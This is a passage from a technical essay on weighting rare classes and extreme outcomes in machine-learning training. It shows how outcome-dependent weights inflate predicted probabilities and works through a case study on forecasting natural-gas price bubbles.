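| Class-balanced | 1 | 61.8 | 40.1 | 15.5 | 45.1 |
| Gradual | 0 rising to 1 | 61.9 | 43.2 | 19.4 | 47.2 |

Square-root sampling did better than equal sampling even on the rarest classes, which equal sampling is supposed to help most. Memorization would explain this, since equal sampling draws as often from a class with five pictures as from one with 1,280, so the model sees the same five over and over. A schedule that moved slowly from natural to equal sampling did slightly better than either fixed exponent.

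*Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* (2026) repeats the comparison with loss weights on the long-tailed 100-class images, averaging three runs. The columns give percent accuracy at three levels of imbalance.

| Loss weights | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 41.6 | 36.8 |
| Square-root | 47.9 | 42.5 | 35.7 |
| Effective number | 48.1 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
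| Inverse-frequency | 47.7 | 38.2 | 25.3 |
| Set from current losses | 52.6 | 47.9 | 43.1 |

At an imbalance of 50, square-root weights and full inverse-frequency weights performed about the same. At 200, full weights performed very badly, and even square-root weights did worse than no weights. Square-root weights are therefore a safer default than full weights, though not safe at every imbalance.

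These image studies all measured accuracy on class-balanced test sets, where a model can score higher by predicting rare classes more often than they occur in practice. The exponent that gives the best accuracy on these tests could be a bad choice for a risk forecast.

### Where one half is optimal

There is a derivation that gives exactly one half, but it answers a question about collecting data. Suppose the model learns each group separately, and its error on a group falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of observations from that group. If a group makes up a share p of the cases that the model will face, and all groups are equally noisy, the total error is proportional to

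sum over groups of p / n

In the best allocation of a fixed number of observations, moving an observation between groups gains nothing. This requires p / n² to be the same for every group, so n must be proportional to √p. *Designing Customer Feedback for Subscription Boxes* (2026) proves the general rule for errors of the form c / n, where c can differ between groups for any reason.

The gain is considerable. For 10,000 observations from the running example:

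| Allocation | Ordinary | Tail | Total error (× 10,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 9,500 | 500 | 2.00 |
| Square-root | 8,134 | 1,866 | 1.44 |
| Equal | 5,000 | 5,000 | 2.00 |

The root cuts the error by 28%, while full balancing gains nothing over leaving the data alone.

The 1,866 tail observations have to be new, because giving 500 events more weight doesn't add observations. In a model that learns each group separately, a larger weight on the tail would leave the tail error unchanged. The derivation therefore supports using the square root to decide which cases to collect or simulate. It also gives the square root some support when data are plentiful and computing time is scarce, as was roughly true of the word2vec and hashtag projects. It doesn't directly support a square-root loss weight on a fixed set of 500 events.

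Even for collecting data, the exponent depends on how fast errors fall. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) shows this for surveys that combine human answers with answers from a language model. Its square-root rule, which sets the sample for each question by how noisy that question is, holds for squared error. For absolute error, which falls only as 1/√n, the rule becomes a cube root. The same reasoning applied to group frequencies gives a = 1/3. More generally, if the error falls as n^(−γ), then

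a = γ / (1 + γ)

which is one half only if γ = 1. Large language models seem to learn more slowly than that. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) quotes an estimate of about 0.34 for how their loss falls with the amount of data, which would put a near 0.25. That estimate describes whole training sets, so it is a loose guide to any single group.

The same work analyzes a learner that fully learns a situation from one example and never forgets it. For two situations, its formula for the best training frequencies reduces to a = 1 − 1/(D − 1), where D is the number of examples the learner sees. With two examples, the best training frequencies are the natural ones. With three, the square root is exactly right, and with ten, a is already 0.89. When there are more situations, a small D can make it best to leave out the rarest. In an example with frequencies of 50%, 30%, 15%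 and 5%, the rarest situation gets none of the training if D is 5 and almost 20% if D is 20. Real networks generalize between situations and need many examples, so these numbers don't carry over to them, but it makes sense that a larger D leaves more room for rare cases.

With unlimited data, theory gives exponents other than one half. If the goal is equal accuracy across classes, *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) states that full inverse-frequency weights are statistically optimal in the limit. *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario* (2026) also derives weights of one over the class count, by analyzing the symmetrical arrangement that a classifier's features tend to reach late in training. If the goal is good performance on cases as they naturally occur, the best training mixture in the limit is the natural one, which corresponds to an exponent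 of a = 0. *Advancement or Acceleration?* (2026) shows this for training data from two domains, and adds that extra data from the harder domain can still help when data are scarce. An exponent of one half is therefore at most a compromise for limited data.

The best exponent can even exceed one. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, studied retraining only the last layer of a classifier, with the aim of making the error on the worse of two classes as small as possible. For two bell-shaped classes of equal spread and a squared-error loss, they derived the best weight on the rare class. With the shares of the running example it is

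19 + 18 × δ / (0.1 − δ)

where δ is the number of inputs to the last layer divided by the number of observations. With 200 inputs and 10,000 observations, the best weight is 23.5, and with 500 inputs it is 37, or an exponent of about 1.2. At 1,000 inputs no finite weight makes the two errors equal. In their tests on photographs of faces, scarcer data also called for a larger weight. This seems to contradict the collapse of full weights in the 100-class comparison, but those experiments trained whole networks, which can memorize a handful of images. A last layer with fewer inputs than observations has much less room to do so.

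### Tuning the exponent or capping the weights

The best exponent a depends on the goal, the amount of data and the part of the network being trained, so it makes sense to tune it on data held out from training, using the score that matters in practice. For probability forecasts, that score is the ordinary log-likelihood on unweighted data.

The best weights also depend on how hard each event is to learn, not only on its frequency. In *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, Dai and Zheng (2026) modeled how language models learn from several kinds of text and found that the best mixture shifts toward the kinds that are harder to learn. Weights based on a power of the frequency cannot account for such differences in difficulty, so they always favor the rarer event, even when it has an obvious warning sign and may need no extra weight, while a more common event with subtle causes may need a lot.

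That may be part of why weights set from current losses did so well in the 100-class comparison. *Rethinking Loss Reweighting for Imbalance Learning as an Inverse Problem* chooses each class's weight so that the weight times the class's loss is close to the average loss over all classes. This rule alone lowers the weight of classes with high losses. A second factor, with its own adjustable exponent, raises the weight of classes that appear in few batches.

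Kang and colleagues gained more accuracy by adjusting the classifier after training than by using any sampling exponent. They trained the network on natural class frequencies, then divided each class's last-layer weights by their norm raised to a power between 0 and 1. A higher power increased accuracy on rare classes and reduced it on common ones. With a well-chosen power, accuracy over all classes was 49.4%, compared with 46.8% for square-root sampling and 47.2% for the gradual schedule. They concluded that natural sampling gives the most useful features and that the imbalance mainly needs correcting in the last layer.

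Capping the weights is another option, and it works differently from taking the square root once there are more than two groups. For three rare groups that make up 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of the data, the inverse-frequency weights are 20, 200 and 2,000. The square root reduces these to about 4.5, 14 and 45, while a cap of 20 gives all three groups the same weight. The cap fully corrects for the rarity of the 5% group without giving more weight to groups with hardly any data. The square root weakens the correction for every group and still gives the largest weight to the group with the least data to support it. If a few nearly empty groups cause the problem, as they did in Yang and Gerber's climate data, a cap is the more direct remedy.

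Of the methods in the 100-class comparison, effective-number weights are the closest to a cap, and they outperform square-root weights at all three imbalances, by 0.3, 0.9 and 3.4 points. Some of that advantage may come from tuning, because only the effective-number weights have a parameter to adjust.

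## How weighting by outcome inflates predicted probabilities

For an event that occurs 5% of the time, the constant model predicts a probability of 19% under square-root weights and 51% under full weights. A model with good inputs makes the same kind of error in every forecast. If the weight depends on the outcome, the forecast that minimizes expected loss differs from the true probability, and neither more data nor a larger network removes that difference.

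### The forecast with the lowest weighted loss

Let x be the input, y the outcome, and p(y | x) the true probability of y given x. An outcome-dependent weight w(y) is one set by the value that the model has to predict, such as 20 if a day turns out to be a tail event and 1 if it does not. For one particular input, suppose the model forecasts the probabilities q(y). Its expected weighted negative log-likelihood is

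expected loss = − the sum over all outcomes of p(y | x) × w(y) × log q(y)

Let Z be the sum of w(y) × p(y | x) over all outcomes, which is the average weight at this input, and define

r(y) = w(y) × p(y | x) / Z

The values r(y) add up to 1, so r is itself a probability distribution. Replacing p(y | x) × w(y) with Z × r(y) gives

expected loss = Z × (− the sum of r(y) × log q(y))

Z does not depend on the forecast, so it does not affect which forecast is best. The expression in brackets is what the unweighted loss would be if outcomes followed r instead of p.

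The last step is to show that q = r minimizes that expression. For any positive number t, log t is at most t − 1, and the two are equal only at t = 1. With t = q(y) / r(y), this gives

the sum of r(y) × log(q(y) / r(y)) ≤ the sum of (q(y) − r(y)) = 1 − 1 = 0

So the sum of r(y) × log q(y) never exceeds the sum of r(y) × log r(y), and the two are equal only if q equals r everywhere. The best forecast under the weighted loss is therefore w(y) × p(y | x) divided by its sum over all y. The same proof works for a continuous outcome, with integrals in place of sums.

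Sampling weights lead to the same forecast as loss weights. If a program draws observations with outcome y at a rate proportional to s(y), the outcomes in its batches at a given x follow s(y) × p(y | x) divided by its sum over all y, and an unweighted loss recovers that distribution. When a program uses both methods, w(y) is the combined weight.

The proof requires the weight to differ between possible outcomes of the same input. A weight that depends only on the input, as in the price forecasts of Dumitrescu and colleagues, is the same for every outcome and cancels out. The proof also describes the optimum of a model that can represent any distribution, which a real network may not reach.

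### What happens to the odds

For a yes-or-no event with true probability p and effective weight w, the formula becomes

forecast = w × p / (w × p + 1 − p)

Dividing this by one minus itself gives a simpler rule:

forecast odds = w × true odds

| True probability | Forecast at weight 4.47 | Forecast at weight 20 | Forecast at weight 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 17% | 80% |
| 5% | 19% | 51% | 95% |
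| 30% | 66% | 90% | 99% |

The relative error is largest where the event is least likely. A weight of 20 multiplies a 30% probability by 3, a 5% probability by 10 and a 1% probability by 17, and the factor approaches 20 as the true probability approaches zero. In percentage points, the error at this weight is largest when the true probability is 18%, which becomes 82%.

The calibrated model from the earlier example gives 9,000 observations a 2% chance of being tail events and the other 1,000 a 32% chance. With a weight of 20, the same model would forecast 29% and 90%. Those forecasts add up to about 3,500 tail events where there are 500, and about 2,400 of the 3,000 surplus events fall in the low-risk group. The order of the cases stays the same, because a higher true probability always gives a higher forecast, so measures based only on ranking can't detect the problem.

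The inflation also depends on how uncertain the outcome is. The constant model, which assigns every day the same probability, would imply about 5,100 tail events at the same weight. A model that predicted every outcome correctly and with certainty would imply exactly 500, the actual number, because multiplying the odds does not change a probability of 0 or 1.

Negative log-likelihood is not the only loss with this property. Caplin, Martin and Marx (2022), in *Calibrating for Class Weights by Modeling Machine Learning*, proved the odds rule for every differentiable loss on a yes-or-no event that has the true probability as its unique best forecast. The squared error of a probability is one example. With any such loss, an event pulls the forecast q up by some factor times 1 − q, and a non-event pulls it down by the same factor times q. At the best forecast the weighted pulls balance:

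w × p × (1 − q) = (1 − p) × q

The factor has cancelled, and solving for q gives the formula above whatever the loss was.

Caplin and colleagues tested the odds rule on networks that detect pneumonia in a collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained the networks with pneumonia cases weighted 1, 9 or 99 times as heavily as other cases. Only equal weights produced calibrated probabilities. At the other two weights, the observed pneumonia rates lay close to the curve that the rule predicts. Under the rule, an image with a 1% chance of pneumonia receives a forecast of 50% when the weight is 99. The researchers averaged the predictions of several networks at each weight, which reduces random error, so a single network could follow the curve less closely.

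With more than two classes, a large weight doesn't guarantee a higher forecast. *Misaligned by Design* (Autor, Caplin and colleagues, 2025) also derives the multi-class form, in which each class's probability is multiplied by its weight and divided by the sum of these products. That sum, Z, is the average weight at that input, so a class's forecast rises only if its weight is above Z. Suppose a day has a 70% chance of ordinary weather with weight 1, a 28% chance of a strong storm with weight 20, and a 2% chance of an extreme storm with weight 2,000. Z is then 46.3, and the forecasts are 1.5%, 12% and 86%. The strong storm is underpredicted by more than half despite its weight of 20, because most of the probability goes to the extreme storm.

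### A flat forecast from an uninformative input

For a continuous outcome such as rainfall or a price, full inverse-density weighting gives each observation a weight of 1 / p(y), where p(y) is the density of that value across the whole training set. The forecast density is then proportional to

p(y | x) / p(y)

If the input carries no information about the outcome, p(y | x) equals p(y) and the ratio p(y | x)/p(y) is 1 for every y, so the forecast is flat over the range of outcomes. The correct forecast would be the overall distribution of outcomes, in which extreme values are rare.

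Suppose outcomes follow a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and the training data run from −4 to 4. When the input is uninformative, the true chance of a value above 1.64 is 5%, and the chance of one above 3 is about 0.13%. The flat forecast gives 29.5% and 12.5%. If the training data ran from −5 to 5, the forecast for values above 3 would rise to 20%, so the predicted risk depends on how extreme the training data happen to be. On an unlimited range, no flat probability distribution exists, and the weighted loss has no minimum for an uninformative input.

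Histogram weights inflate the probabilities of rare outcomes in a similar way. The 20-bin scheme of Shi and colleagues gives every occupied bin the same total weight. If all 20 bins contain data, a model given an uninformative input forecasts a probability of 5% for each bin. A bin that holds one of 10,000 observations therefore gets a probability of 5% instead of 0.01%, a 500-fold increase.

Most inputs carry some information about the outcome, but weighting can still distort forecasts substantially. In a simulation from *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015), each outcome is normally distributed with mean μ and variance 2/3. The mean μ is itself normally distributed across cases, with mean zero and variance 1/3, so outcomes as a whole follow the standard normal distribution. A perfect forecaster knows μ for each case but not the outcome, and therefore forecasts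 a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 2/3. Full inverse-density weighting would divide this forecast's density by the standard normal density. After normalization, the result is a normal distribution with mean 3μ and variance 2, so both the mean and the variance triple.

| Weighting | Forecast mean | Forecast variance | Chance of exceeding 1.64 if μ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ | 2/3 | 8% |
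| Square root of inverse density | 1.5μ | 1 | 19% |
| Full inverse density | 3μ | 2 | 46% |

Applying the full weight in both the sampling and the loss inflates the predicted probability of extreme outcomes more than applying it once. The combined weight grows faster toward the extremes than the true density falls, so most of the forecast probability ends up near the most extreme values in the training range.

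People sometimes want a flat starting point. *Balanced MSE for Imbalanced Visual Regression* (2022) considers test data in which every outcome value is equally common, but the inputs that accompany each value are distributed as they were in training. For such data, an uninformative input should produce a flat forecast, which gives every value the same probability. The paper's loss is designed to recover this balanced forecast, so it shouldn't be judged by how well it matches natural frequencies, although a flood forecast does have to match how often floods occur.

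### Why the weighted score is improper

Statisticians usually state the same result in terms of scoring rules. A proper scoring rule is a score for probability forecasts whose expected value is best when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. Negative log-likelihood and the Brier score are both proper. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability of an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to a whole distribution by integrating it over every threshold.

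Gneiting and Ranjan (2011), in *Comparing Density Forecasts Using Threshold- and Quantile-Weighted Scoring Rules*, showed that a proper score becomes improper when multiplied by a weight that varies with the outcome. The proof above needs only a small change. Taking Z outside the sum leaves what the expected unweighted score would be if outcomes followed r. Because that score is proper, the best forecast is r. A forecaster who knows p can therefore get a better expected weighted score by reporting r instead, a practice known as hedging.

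The problem is most severe when the weight is 1 above some threshold and 0 below it, because forecasts then count only if an extreme event occurs. Lerch and colleagues call this the forecaster's dilemma, because always predicting calamity becomes a good strategy. One of their examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and a government official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. The country's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015.

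Their simulation shows how misleading such a test can be. It compares the perfect forecaster with an "unconditional" one, who always forecasts the overall distribution, and an "extremist", who adds 2.5 to the mean of every perfect forecast. Lower scores are better.

| Forecaster | Log-likelihood loss, all cases | Log-likelihood loss, top 5% | Squared error, all cases | Squared error, top 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
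| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster over all cases but the best on the top 5% of outcomes. Lerch and colleagues found that this reversal disappears when outcomes are highly predictable. The perfect forecast is then already close to each extreme outcome, so adding 2.5 overshoots it. Gneiting and Ranjan's method also emphasizes the tail but keeps the score proper.

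Training on an improper score produces models that overstate the probability of extreme outcomes. Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, using a statistical model that turns a set of weather simulations into a probability distribution for wind speed at 124 British stations. They trained it once on the ordinary CRPS and once on the CRPS multiplied by a weight that depended on the observed wind speed. The weight was 1 above the 90th percentile and fell exponentially below it, a scheme adapted from work on rainfall.

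On new data from only the strongest winds, the weighted model's root-mean-square error was 86% better than the ordinary model's, and its CRPS was 26% better. But over all the new data, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed the 90th percentile was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds much too often. Its weighted loss on the new data was still 9.5% lower than the ordinary model's, so testing on held-out data does not reveal the bias if the test uses the same weights as the training.

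Unweighted training can get the tail wrong too. Wessel, Schillinger and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models*, trained three kinds of wind-speed model, ranging from a simple linear formula to a generative neural network, on the ordinary CRPS. None gave calibrated forecasts of extreme winds, and in the simplest model the tail was too light. Training on a proper score guarantees the true distribution only if the model can represent it and has enough data. When an unweighted model underpredicts extremes, weighting by outcome does move its forecasts in the right direction. But the weighting scheme determines how far they move, regardless of the size of the error, so it would correct the error only by chance.

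### When the shift gives the right decision

The case for reweighting is much stronger when the output is a decision. Many classifiers raise an alarm when their forecast exceeds 50%. After weighting, that happens when w × p is greater than 1 − p, or

p > 1 / (1 + w)

With a weight of 20, a 50% cutoff on the reweighted model is the same as a cutoff of 1/21, or 4.8%, on the calibrated one. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) proves the general result for any pair of cutoffs, stated as a factor by which to multiply the number of ordinary examples. To make a 50% cutoff equivalent to one of 4.8%, that factor is 1/20, which has the same effect as giving the tail a weight of 20.

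If a miss does r times as much harm as a false alarm, the cutoff that minimizes expected harm is 1 / (1 + r). The cutoff of 1 / (1 + w) matches it when the weight w equals r. For example, if missing a tail event is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, a weight of 20 with the default cutoff leads to the right decisions, even though every predicted probability is too high.

The table applies a 50% cutoff to the model with 9,000 low-risk and 1,000 high-risk observations.

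| Weight | Equivalent cutoff on the calibrated model | Forecast for 2% cases | Forecast for 32% cases | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2% | 32% | 0 |
| 4.47 | 18.3% | 8% | 68% | 1,000 |
| 20 | 4.8% | 29% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 400 | 0.25% | 89% | 99% | 10,000 |

Weights of 4.47 and 20 produce the same alarms, although the predicted risk for the low-risk cases is more than three times as high with a weight of 20. A weight of 400 triggers an alarm for every observation, including those with a 2% risk. Warning about a 2% risk is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 49 times as bad as a false alarm.

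An inverse-frequency weight depends on how rare an outcome is, not on how much harm an error does, so it matches the costs of errors only by coincidence. In a well-known German credit dataset that Elkan discusses, lending to someone who defaults costs 5 and turning away someone who would repay costs 1. Those costs imply a weight of 5 on defaulters, or a cutoff of 1/6 on the unweighted probability of default, whether defaulters make up 30% of applicants or 3%. The *mlr Tutorial* (2016), a guide to a machine-learning package, derives the same weight for its credit example. It also notes that the theoretical weight may not suit every learning method and shows how to tune it.

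The equivalence also holds for only one cutoff at a time. A person who wants an alarm only when an event is more likely than not cannot use a 50% cutoff on the reweighted model. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the cutoff as r / (r + r′), where r here is the ratio of the classes in training and r′ the ratio in use. In the running example these ratios are 20/19 and 1/19, so the cutoff is 20/21, or 95%. Users who weigh false alarms and missed events differently can share a calibrated model without knowing how it was trained. If the model is reweighted, they need to know the weight, because a forecast of 51% doesn't show on its own that the event's probability is 5%.

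This equivalence does not hold for decisions that use the probability itself. An insurer who charges the expected loss on a 1% risk of losing $100,000 should charge $1,000, but would charge about $16,800 using the forecast from a model with a weight of 20. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018), a survey of training with incomplete labels, likewise limits rebalancing to classification at a chosen threshold and excludes its use for unbiased probability estimates.

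Even when the weight matches the relative harm of each kind of error, training with it may not be the best way to reach good decisions. Elkan advised users of Bayesian classifiers and decision trees to train on the data as they are and then make decisions from the predicted probabilities. He reasoned that a Bayesian classifier learns each class separately, so changing the class balance mainly changes its estimate of how common each class is.

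Autor and colleagues tested the same approach on deep networks for chest X-rays and everyday images. In six of their seven comparisons, they assumed that errors on one class mattered 99 times as much as errors on the others, and in the seventh they used inverse-frequency weights. They trained one set of networks with those weights and another without, then applied the multi-class formula to the unweighted networks' predictions. Over five runs each, the unweighted networks had a lower average weighted loss in all seven comparisons, by between 1.4% and 27%, even though the other networks had trained on that loss. The gains in classification decisions were smaller. The largest was for pneumonia, where a weighted measure of correct decisions rose from 0.292 to 0.309, and for two of the other X-ray diagnoses there was no difference to three decimal places.

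Autor and colleagues attribute the result to a weaker incentive to learn. With a weight of 99, the best forecasts for true probabilities of 30% and 60% are 97.7% and 99.3%, so a network gains little from distinguishing them. This can't be the full explanation, because the same weight spreads the best forecasts for true probabilities of 1% and 2% to 50% and 67%, and these low probabilities are the important ones when the cutoff is 1%. Autor and colleagues acknowledge that the incentive is stronger at extreme probabilities. The noisier gradients that An and colleagues found with large loss weights could also have contributed, but the experiments do not separate the two causes.

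## Weighting by input, and a worked case in price forecasting

A flood model can be trained with extra weight on days that end in a flood, or on days that begin with the river already high. The first weight depends on the outcome and inflates the forecasts. The second is an input-dependent weight, set only by what the model receives as input, and it leaves the best forecast unchanged if the model is flexible enough.

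### Why the weight cancels

Let v(x) be the weight of an observation with input x, and p(x) the share of observations that have that input. The expected weighted loss is then

expected loss = the sum over all inputs of p(x) × v(x) × (expected loss of the forecast at x)

A model that can fit its forecast separately at each input can minimize this sum one term at a time. In each term, p(x) × v(x) is a positive number that multiplies the loss, so it doesn't change which forecast is best. With negative log-likelihood, or any other proper scoring rule, the best forecast is the true distribution p(y | x).

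Sampling weights behave the same way. If a program draws high-river days 20 times as often, those days fill more of each batch, but the share of them followed by a flood stays the same. Statisticians call this covariate shift, which means the distribution of inputs changes while the distribution of outcomes for each input does not.

The argument requires a positive weight wherever the model has to make forecasts, because an input with zero weight contributes nothing to the loss. It also assumes that the model never has to trade accuracy at one input for accuracy at another. A model that is too simple must make that trade, and the weights then determine which inputs it fits well.

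### When the model cannot tell inputs apart

Suppose the 500 tail observations in the running example are extreme states, such as days when a price is already very high. Suppose also that an extreme outcome follows 40% of them and 1% of the 9,500 ordinary states. That makes 200 extreme outcomes after extreme states and 95 after ordinary ones.

A model that can't see the state has to give one answer for every case. Without weights, that answer is 295 / 10,000, or 2.95%. With a weight of 20 on the extreme states, it becomes

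(200 × 20 + 95) / (500 × 20 + 9,500) = 4,095 / 19,500 = 21%

A flexible model that takes the state as input forecasts 40% and 1% with or without the weight. The last column of the table shows what would happen if the weight of 20 were applied to the extreme outcomes instead.

| Forecast | No weights | Weight 20 on extreme states | Weight 20 on extreme outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible model, extreme state | 40% | 40% | 93% |
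| Flexible model, ordinary state | 1% | 1% | 17% |
| One answer for all states | 2.95% | 21% | 38% |

The single prediction of 21% is seven times the average true probability. It is 21 times the true probability in ordinary states but only about half the true probability in extreme states.

The bias returns because the weight now varies among observations that have identical model inputs. The 295 observations with an extreme outcome have an average weight of 13.9, and the other 9,705 have an average weight of 1.59. Weighting therefore multiplies the true odds by about 8.7, which raises the predicted probability from 2.95% to 21%. A weight based on information that the model lacks acts as an outcome-dependent weight, and its strength depends on how closely that information is related to the outcome. If extreme outcomes were equally common after both kinds of state, the ratio of the average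 weights would be 1 and there would be no bias.

Most models can tell inputs apart to some extent but can't fit every input perfectly. Suppose the 9,500 ordinary states consist of 8,000 calm and 1,500 unsettled ones, and the true chance of an extreme outcome is 3% in calm states, 4% in unsettled states and 40% in extreme states. The model is a straight line fitted to the outcomes by squared error, with calm, unsettled and extreme states numbered 0, 1 and 2.

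| State | True probability | Line without weights | Line with weight 20 on extreme states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 3% | 2.1% | 1.5% |
| Unsettled | 4% | 13.7% | 20.1% |
| Extreme | 40% | 25.4% | 38.8% |

The weight nearly corrects the forecast for extreme states but worsens the forecasts for calm and unsettled states, in opposite directions. The forecast for unsettled states gets worse because they lie between the calm states and the extreme ones, which the line now passes close to. A curve with one more parameter could pass through all three points, and then the weight would make no difference. So an input-dependent weight can cause overprediction, but where it does so depends on how the model fails to fit the data.

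### A network for price bubbles

The price forecasts of Dumitrescu and colleagues are a good test of this distinction. They study prices that climb faster and faster and then collapse, and they describe them with noncausal autoregressive processes, in which the present depends on the future. The simplest one is

Xₜ = ψ × Xₜ₊₁ + εₜ

Here the current value is a fraction ψ of the next value plus a random shock εₜ. A very large shock therefore affects the series before it occurs. With ψ = 0.9, the series climbs toward the shock by about 11% per step and drops back afterwards.

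Someone who sees only the current price can't tell how far away the peak is. When the price is far out in the tail, it keeps climbing for at least h more steps with probability ψ^(α × h), and otherwise it has crashed by then. The tail index α measures how heavy the tails of the shocks are, and is 2 for a normal distribution and 1 for the much heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution. With ψ = 0.9 and α = 1.4, the climb lasts at least one more step with probability 86% and at least three more with probability 64%.

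A single predicted price is of little use in this situation, because the average of "much higher" and "back near zero" is a value that seldom occurs. The network instead outputs a whole probability density, built as a weighted sum of simpler ones:

density of the future value y = the sum over components j of πⱼ × f(y; μⱼ, σⱼ, ξⱼ, νⱼ)

Each component f is a skewed t-distribution, a bell-shaped curve that can lean to one side and have heavy tails. The network uses the current price to compute each component's location μ, spread σ, asymmetry ξ, tail thickness ν and share π of the mixture. Two components can then represent the continuation and the crash. The tails of normal distributions, a more common choice, are too thin for such prices. In the first version of the work, the network had ten components, two hidden layers of 64 units and about 8,000 parameters.

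The weights depend on whether the current value Xₜ falls outside a lower or an upper limit. The limits come from a rule for detecting outliers in skewed, heavy-tailed data, which aims to leave 5% of the values outside. An observation whose current value is outside the limits gets the square-root weight in both the sampling and the loss. If exactly 5% of the values are outside, each such observation has an effective weight of 20, as in the running example.

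Peignon, Rossi and Thomas (2026), in *Time Series Forecasting in the Presence of Explosive Bubbles*, apply the same double weighting with a stricter rule of 0.7%. If the rule flags exactly 0.7% of observations, each flagged observation gets a weight of about 12 in each place and 143 in total. In their training sets of 10,000 observations, 70 tail observations would have as much influence as 10,000 ordinary ones, and the effective sample size would fall to about 276.

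The training data in the main simulations and the gas-price study are simulated. For gas prices, Dumitrescu and colleagues first fit a noncausal process to the observed prices and then train the network on a path simulated from it. Extreme states are therefore scarce only because the path is short. A path 20 times as long would contain about 20 times as many, each followed by a new outcome, whereas weighting reuses the existing examples. The longer path takes more computing time, which matters if the network has to be retrained for every forecast.

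### Results on simulated prices

Dumitrescu and colleagues compare the network with four other ways of estimating the density. In the first version, they recalibrate only the network, correcting its probabilities after training. In the revised version, they recalibrate all five methods, which makes the comparison fairer.

The online appendix of Dumitrescu and colleagues gives a formula for the exact density of future values for the simplest process with Cauchy shocks. In the revised version, the network comes closest to the true density at every horizon, both in the tails and over the whole range. The first version reports the gaps as Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average log-likelihood lost by using the forecast density instead of the true one. For starting values in the tails and forecasts five steps ahead, the loss was 0.55 for the network, 1.37 for a method based on decision trees,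 and 18.2 for a kernel estimator, which averages over past cases with similar starting values.

For most noncausal processes no such formula exists, so the other tests use simulated outcomes or known averages. The revised network was best in 294 of 300 comparisons scored against simulated outcomes, and second in five of the remaining six. The first version's results were less convincing. With Cauchy shocks and a one-step horizon, the kernel estimator had a better overall CRPS than the network (2.04 against 2.28).

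The third test compares the mean of each predicted density with the true mean. These are the root-mean-square errors in the revised version for the simplest process, when predicting one step ahead from values in the tails. The closed-form method uses a density formula made for noncausal processes.

| Tail index α | Network | Closed-form method | Kernel estimator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (heaviest tails) | 4.37 | 25.19 | 27.63 |
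| 1.2 | 0.59 | 2.05 | 2.62 |
| 1.4 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 1.6 | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| 1.8 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

The network's advantage is very large when the tails are heaviest, but by α = 1.6 the closed-form method does better. Across all processes and predicted moments, the network had the lowest error in 40 of 64 comparisons in the tails and 46 of 64 in the center.

These results support the method as a whole, but they don't show how much the weights contribute, because the network also differs from its competitors in using a flexible mixture of densities. Root-mean-square error also has no sign, so it can't show whether the network assigns too much or too little probability to extremes.

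### Natural gas prices

The real-data test uses the monthly US natural gas price at Henry Hub, the main North American benchmark, adjusted for inflation. Dumitrescu and colleagues make forecasts from February 1997 to February 2024, up to 24 months ahead, using only the data available at the time. Each month they refit the noncausal process, simulate 2,000 observations for training and 1,000 for recalibration, and train every method from scratch.

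The tail rule also changes because the price can't fall below zero, so only unusually high current prices get extra weight. If the upper limit stays where the two-sided rule puts it, about 2.5% of the simulated observations lie above it, and their effective weight rises to about 40.

The network ranks first in 48 of 63 combinations of score and horizon and second in the other 15. On a likelihood score that emphasizes high prices, it leads at all nine horizons and beats the kernel estimator by 2.0% to 12.1%. Only 74 of the 325 realized prices fall in the region this score emphasizes. Dumitrescu and colleagues also compare the network with three conventional models that forecast a normal distribution from past prices. The network leads in 55 of 63 combinations, but the simplest conventional model is better on five of the seven scores at one month ahead.

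The figures below compare point forecasts 12 months ahead and show where the gains occur. The network's point forecast is the median of its density. Each figure is a model's mean squared error divided by the mean squared error of a no-change forecast, so lower is better. A starting month counts as high-priced if its price exceeds the 90th percentile of the prices known at the time.

| Model | All months | Ordinary starting price | High starting price |
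|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.789 | 0.930 | 0.692 |
| Autoregression on last month's price | 0.837 | 0.617 | 1.455 |
| Exponential smoothing | 0.798 | 0.729 | 0.992 |
| Six-variable model with one lag | 0.766 | 0.617 | 1.182 |

The network is by far the most accurate of the four models when forecasting from high prices, and it beats the other three at eight of the nine horizons. It is the least accurate when forecasting from ordinary prices, where it is barely better than predicting no change.

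A weight on extreme states would produce this pattern in a model that has to compromise between inputs, as it did for the straight line. But the process that generated the training data could also produce it. If the fitted process describes bubbles well and quiet months poorly, a network that learned it perfectly would have the same strengths and weaknesses. Training the network without weights on the same simulated paths would distinguish between the two explanations.

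The high-price forecasts also provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would. At the one-month horizon there are 73 high-priced starting months, many of them from the same few episodes, and 12-month forecasts made in neighboring months share most of the period they cover. The statistical test that Dumitrescu and colleagues use to discard inferior models never leaves just one univariate model. The results also changed between versions. At 18 months, the network's overall error ratio was 0.805 in the first version and 0.935 in the revised one, which models the logarithm of the price and refits everything each month.

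### Does the weighting inflate extremes everywhere?

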